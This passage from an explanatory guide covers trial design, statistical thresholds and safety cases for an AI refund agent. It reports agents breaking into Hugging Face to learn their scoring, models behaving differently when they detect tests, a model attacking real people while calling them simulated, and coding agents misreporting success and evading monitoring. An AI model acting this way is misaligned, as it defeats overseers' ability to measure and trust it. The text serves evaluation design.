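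An agent may also try to find out how a trial is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers. The shop therefore has reason to keep the scoring rules from its agent and to check results against records the agent can't influence. If the shop counts chats that customers mark as "resolved", an agent that discovers this could press dissatisfied customers to mark theirs.

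### Evidence that tests can make agents look worse

Agents can behave worse in tests than in real use, so trial results can be too pessimistic. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations.

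Telling models what an evaluation was for made a substantial difference to their results, although telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Models did better when the stated purpose was correct and worse when it was wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often misstated the purpose in writing. For example, a model that treats a test as a measure of speed might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

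These results may be compatible with peralice's. The sentence that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. The models and tasks also differed. Together, the studies suggest that test awareness can bias a result in either direction, so the shop can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to its error rate.

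*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 had targeted real people during the original test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. These findings are good reasons to be wary of a supplier who might use this uncertainty to dismiss a failure, on the grounds that the agent thought the situation wasn't real.

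### Sampling ordinary use

Agents may behave differently when they recognize a test, and the best protection against this is to judge them on real work. OpenAI argues that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to this problem. A deployment trial therefore has an advantage over a benchmark, as long as nothing reveals the trial to the agent, such as a prompt that mentions a "pilot" or a customer named "Test User 7".

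The shop's random audit of unflagged chats has the same advantage, because software picks the chats after they have ended and the agent can't treat them differently. The sampling is hidden only from the agent. Customers should know that staff may read their chats, and staff should know that audits take place.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% included a severe case of evading monitoring. At that rate, a random sample of 100 sessions would have an 87% chance of including at least one severe case of misrepresenting success, and the same chance of including at least one of evading monitoring.

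The shop can also use ordinary chats to check its staged tests. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2 of 200 staged requests and 12 of 200 similar requests from real customers. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The agent may have recognised the staged requests as tests, or they may have been easier. To find out, the shop could replay some of the real requests with new names and order numbers, which keeps the difficulty the same. Replays of real conversations seem hard to recognise. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as it did for the real conversations.

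Outside reviewers have more trouble using this method, because AI companies usually can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's data, so public data can give outsiders a rough estimate for chatbots. Nobody has shown that this works for agents that use tools. A reviewer of the shop's agent would do better to ask for access to its real chats.

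Covert sampling can't replace deliberate challenges, because an auditor reads about a wrong refusal only after the customer has gone without money they were owed.

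## Planning a trial that can support a safety claim

The kitchenware shop's first trial supported very little, mainly because the shop decided what its results meant after seeing them. In a second trial, it can settle these questions in advance:

| Decision | What the shop writes down before the first request |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent makes a reportable error in fewer than 0.5% of the ordinary refund requests it decides, and passes at most 10% of requests to staff |
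| Meaning of the results | No detected errors support the claim, 1 to 7 leave it open, and 8 or more refute it |
| Reportable error | Any refusal, payment or statement that contradicts the refund policy in force that day, whether or not the customer complains |
| Version | One model, prompt, set of tools and escalation threshold, unchanged to the end |
| Exposure | The first 748 customers whose requests the agent decides, with one request each |
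| Monitoring | An auditor reads every chat next to the order and the policy, with 14 planted wrong refusals among them |
| Challenge | Three testers attack a separate copy of the agent, and their attempts stay out of the count |
| Review | An outsider settles disputed errors, can read any chat and can end the trial |
| Stopping | At once after a payment above £100, a leak of customer data or a third detected error |
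| Publication | All results within ten weeks of the last request, whatever they are |

### The claim and what would refute it

If the shop detects one error, 748 requests are too few to support the claim, but the error does not refute it. If the true rate were exactly 0.5%, the agent would average 3.7 errors in 748 requests and make 8 or more only about 4% of the time. The shop can therefore treat 8 or more errors as strong evidence that the rate is above 0.5%.

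At 250 requests a week, an error rate just below 0.5% could mean about 65 errors a year, so the owner has to be willing to accept that many.

The shop's claim about "ordinary" requests doesn't cover late Christmas returns. These make up only 40 of every 1,000 requests, so collecting 748 of them would take about a year and a half. The shop sends them to staff instead.

The definition of an error also needs to be tested. Two people can apply it separately to 50 old chats, and the shop can rewrite the definition wherever they disagree. Salako and Muhammad likewise want assessors to agree in advance on a rule for deciding which answer is right.

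The fixed version should include a limit on retries. If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, a formula from Bouke gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk of an unauthorised action within a tolerance ε:

*K* = ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

As before, *e* is the chance of an unauthorised action on each attempt, and *h* is the chance that the attempt ends the run for any reason. If *e* is 0.1%, *h* is 20% and the shop tolerates a risk of 0.3%, the agent may make at most four attempts at a refund.

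### Choosing the escalation threshold

The version also includes the confidence level below which the agent passes a request to staff. Raising this threshold gives staff more work but reduces the number of mistakes the agent makes.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for choosing the threshold, which they developed at the AI company Scale AI. They tried it on 750 clinical audits. In each one, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether a CT scan was followed by kidney injury, and states its confidence. A clinician reviews the answers below the threshold. The reliability of agent and clinician together is

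*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ

where *c* is the share of cases the agent keeps, *a* is its accuracy on those cases, and *a*ₕ is the clinicians' accuracy on the rest.

Two models with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of help to reach a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
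| Lowest clinician accuracy at which the system still qualifies | 81% | 68% |

Sonnet's stated confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong, so a clinician could find its mistakes by checking fewer cases.

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, froze it, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached 76%. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to a clinician and scored 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Anyone who changes the threshold after seeing the test results needs a new set of test cases. The shop can do the same by choosing its threshold on chats from the first trial and keeping it fixed during the second.

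The main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time and did not measure it. This matters a good deal, because escalating more cases helps only if people handle them better than the agent would. Suppose the shop's agent would get 20 of 1,000 requests wrong, and staff get 5% of whatever they receive wrong:

| Requests passed to staff | Agent's errors | Staff errors | Total |
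|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| The 300 with the lowest confidence | 4 | 15 | 19 |

The first 100 escalations remove 12 of the agent's errors, but staff introduce 5 of their own. The next 200 remove only 4 more, while staff introduce another 10, so the stricter threshold triples the work and leaves 6 more errors.

The shop's claim includes the 10% limit because an agent could otherwise avoid errors by making no decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified in the clinical test only by sending every case to a clinician.

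### Setting the number of cases

The number of requests depends on how many errors the shop will allow and how many its monitoring catches. The last column gives the chance that a good agent, with a true error rate of 0.1%, passes the trial:

| Detected errors allowed | Share of errors caught | Independent requests needed | Chance that a good agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 598 | 55% |
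| 0 | At least 80% | 748 | 55% |
| 1 | 100% | 947 | about 75% |
| 1 | At least 80% | 1,185 | about 75% |

If the trial allows no errors, an agent whose error rate is one-fifth of the claimed maximum would still fail nearly half the time. Allowing one error would lengthen the shop's trial by about two weeks. If the supplier wants that allowance, it has to ask for it before the trial starts.

The assumption that the auditor catches at least 80% of errors also needs evidence, which can come from planting 14 errors for her to find. If she caught fewer than 80% of errors in general, she would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 14 (0.8^14 is 4.4%), so catching them all supports the figure at 95% confidence. The supervisor in the earlier example caught 14 of 20, which is far too few to support it. The planted errors should all be wrong refusals, because those are harder to notice than overpayments.

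If the auditor misses one planted error, the lower limit on her sensitivity falls to about 70%, and 748 clean requests support an error rate below 0.57% instead of 0.5%. The shop could plan for one miss by planting 22 errors from the start.

The claims about the requests and the auditor each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence in both, the shop would need 921 clean requests and 17 planted errors, with the auditor catching all 17.

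The protocol counts each customer once because, as Chatrath and colleagues warn, several cases from one customer are not independent. Reading the 748 real and 14 planted chats is feasible, since it takes about 64 hours at five minutes a chat.

### Stopping rules, repeated looks and fresh starts

The shop can be as strict as it likes about stopping the trial for harm, because a stopped trial counts as a failure and so the rule can never help a bad agent pass. Stopping at three detected errors would also rarely fail a good agent. If the monitoring catches 80% of errors, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 2% chance of reaching three detected errors in 748 requests. An agent with an error rate of 2% would reach three after about 190 requests on average, or roughly a week.

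Extending a trial after seeing the results is more dangerous. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 0.5% and monitoring catches every error. A trial of 598 requests that allows no errors would wrongly pass the agent 5% of the time, and so would a trial of 947 requests that allows one. But if the shop plans the shorter trial, finds one error and then extends it to 947 requests, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 7.6%. With two more extensions of the same kind, it reaches about 11%. Drug trial boards face the same problem when they check their results repeatedly.

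Restarting the count after a fix seems more reasonable because the old requests tested a different version, but if the fix did nothing, each restart gives the same agent another 5% chance of passing by luck. Over three attempts, that adds up to 14%. If the shop restarted after every detected error for a year and no fix worked, an agent with an error rate of 0.5% would have about a 92% chance of producing 748 clean requests in a row at some point.

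The shop can solve this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand. If it allows two, it can give each a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass by requiring 921 clean requests instead of 748. It also has to publish the first attempt, including the error that ended it.

The shop could easily neglect its promise to publish if the results are bad, so it should give the outside reviewer a dated copy of the protocol and the right to publish the results herself if the shop hasn't done so within the ten weeks. Most of that time is for following up each request for 42 days.

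### Expanding in stages

If the second trial succeeds, the shop can reduce its monitoring step by step. A current example is Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health, which runs until 5 October 2027. Nolla's AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor about their acne. It chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

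The pilot has three stages:

| Patients | What physicians do | Upper bound if nobody has found an error by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review each prescription afterwards, every day | About 0.6% |
| Everyone after that | Review a sample each week | Depends on how many they review |

These bounds assume that physicians catch every error and that the AI doesn't change. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as "covering 500 patients", which could also mean 500 more after the first 100, in which case the second bound would be 0.5%.

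The first stage is unlikely to pass without a disagreement between clinicians and the AI. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If the rate is 96%, we would expect about four disagreements in the first 100 patients, and the chance of having none is less than 2%. Four disagreements in 100 patients would be compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from 1.1% to 9.9%. A good plan therefore sets in advance how many disagreements, and of what severity, would keep the pilot in its first stage.

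Moving to the second stage reduces patient protection more than it weakens the evidence. Physicians still read every prescription, so the number of reviewed prescriptions grows as fast as before, but a patient may already be using the wrong cream when a physician finds the mistake. Physicians may also be more willing to accept a prescription that has already gone out.

Evidence accumulates much more slowly in the third stage because physicians review only a sample of cases. Suppose the AI treats 100 new patients a week and physicians review 10 of them. Reviewing another 500 cases would take 50 weeks, compared with five under full review. If an update made the AI wrong in 2% of cases, full review would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error in the first week, while reviewing the sample would have only an 18% chance. Slower detection may be acceptable for acne cream, but with a blood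 thinner, a fault that went unnoticed for weeks could kill someone.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract with Nolla and the state's licensing division, makes the safety protocol binding, which a press release would not. Every party must sign any amendment. The agreement lets Nolla give de-identified patient data to outside auditors whom the state has vetted. It also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs, which Doctronic had tried to do.

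### Confidence bootstrapping

Utah's stages end at round numbers of patients. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to base the size of each stage on evidence instead. They developed the method for driverless cars, which would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a low enough accident rate in advance. Their method supports a more modest claim, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will cause no accidents over the next year.

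The "confidence horizon" is how much further the cars can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Each stretch of safe driving extends the horizon, which justifies more driving.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work for a disaster at the shop. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the agent can never delete the customer database, and has no idea how likely a deletion is if she is wrong. After *n* requests without a deletion, the chance of one in the next *m* requests is at most the largest value of

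0.1*u*(1 − *u*^(*m*/*n*)) / (0.9 + 0.1*u*)

where *u*, the chance that an unsafe agent would have survived the first *n* requests, can be anything from 0 to 1. For as many requests again, the answer is 2.6%. For three times as many, it is 4.9%. With a limit of 5%, a clean record of 1,000 requests therefore justifies about 3,000 more, and a clean record of 4,000 justifies about 12,000 more.

The horizon is counted in requests, so a larger rollout reaches it sooner. One shop would take 12 weeks to handle 3,000 requests, while 40 shops would take about two days. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about growing fleets and suggest controlling the growth rate to keep the risk within the limit.

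*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a set of slides on driverless cars, is much more sceptical. It lists phased deployment among the bootstrapping schemes that "won't work the way you hope they will", and calls testing without a driver unsafe in itself. The objection is serious because people around the first cars bear a risk before any safety record exists to justify it.

The calculation partly supports the sceptics. Before the first request, the only limit on the risk is the assessor's 10% doubt. If she were only 50% sure that a deletion was impossible, the risk over the same number of further requests would be up to 17% instead of 2.6%. The first stage therefore has to rest on something other than the trial, such as a database permission that rules out deletion or a person who approves each action. A refund agent can have both, but a car in traffic can't wait for someone to approve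 each turn.

### Joining the trial to other evidence

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, the main claim is usually too vague to test, so the writer breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. Any claim without support counts as an assumption.

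Suppose the shop wants to claim that the agent can handle ordinary refunds for a year without a supervisor:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs in fewer than 0.5% of the requests it decides | The second trial | The auditor relied on the same wrong delivery date as the agent |
| No customer receives more than £100 too much | An engineer's check of the payment tool | The agent splits a £180 refund into two payments |
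| Difficult requests go to staff | The deliberate challenges and the escalation log | Staff change the threshold in a busy week |
| Next year's agent and requests resemble the trial's | A log of changes and replays of old chats | The supplier updates the model without telling the shop |
| The shop will notice if errors increase | A monthly audit with planted errors | Nobody has time to read the sample |

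The trial supports only the first row directly. A safety case helps the shop notice the other four, but it also makes it easier to overstate confidence in the whole case. If the shop is 95% confident in each of the five rows, its doubts could add up to 25%, so its confidence in the whole case could be as low as 75%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how to combine such doubts as a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will have to judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

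The shop also has to update its safety case when the agent changes. Chatrath and colleagues offer a sensible rule for how much work each kind of change requires. If the shop changes only its target, it can recalculate from the old records. If it changes the definition of an error, it can judge the old chats again, provided the logs contain the information required to apply the new definition. If it changes the agent, it has to run new cases.

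A missing row is the hardest failure to spot. Bloomfield and colleagues require a separate argument that the smaller claims are together enough to support the main one. The shop would struggle to write that argument because its table has no row for customer data. All five claims could be true of an agent that gives a customer's home address to a stranger.
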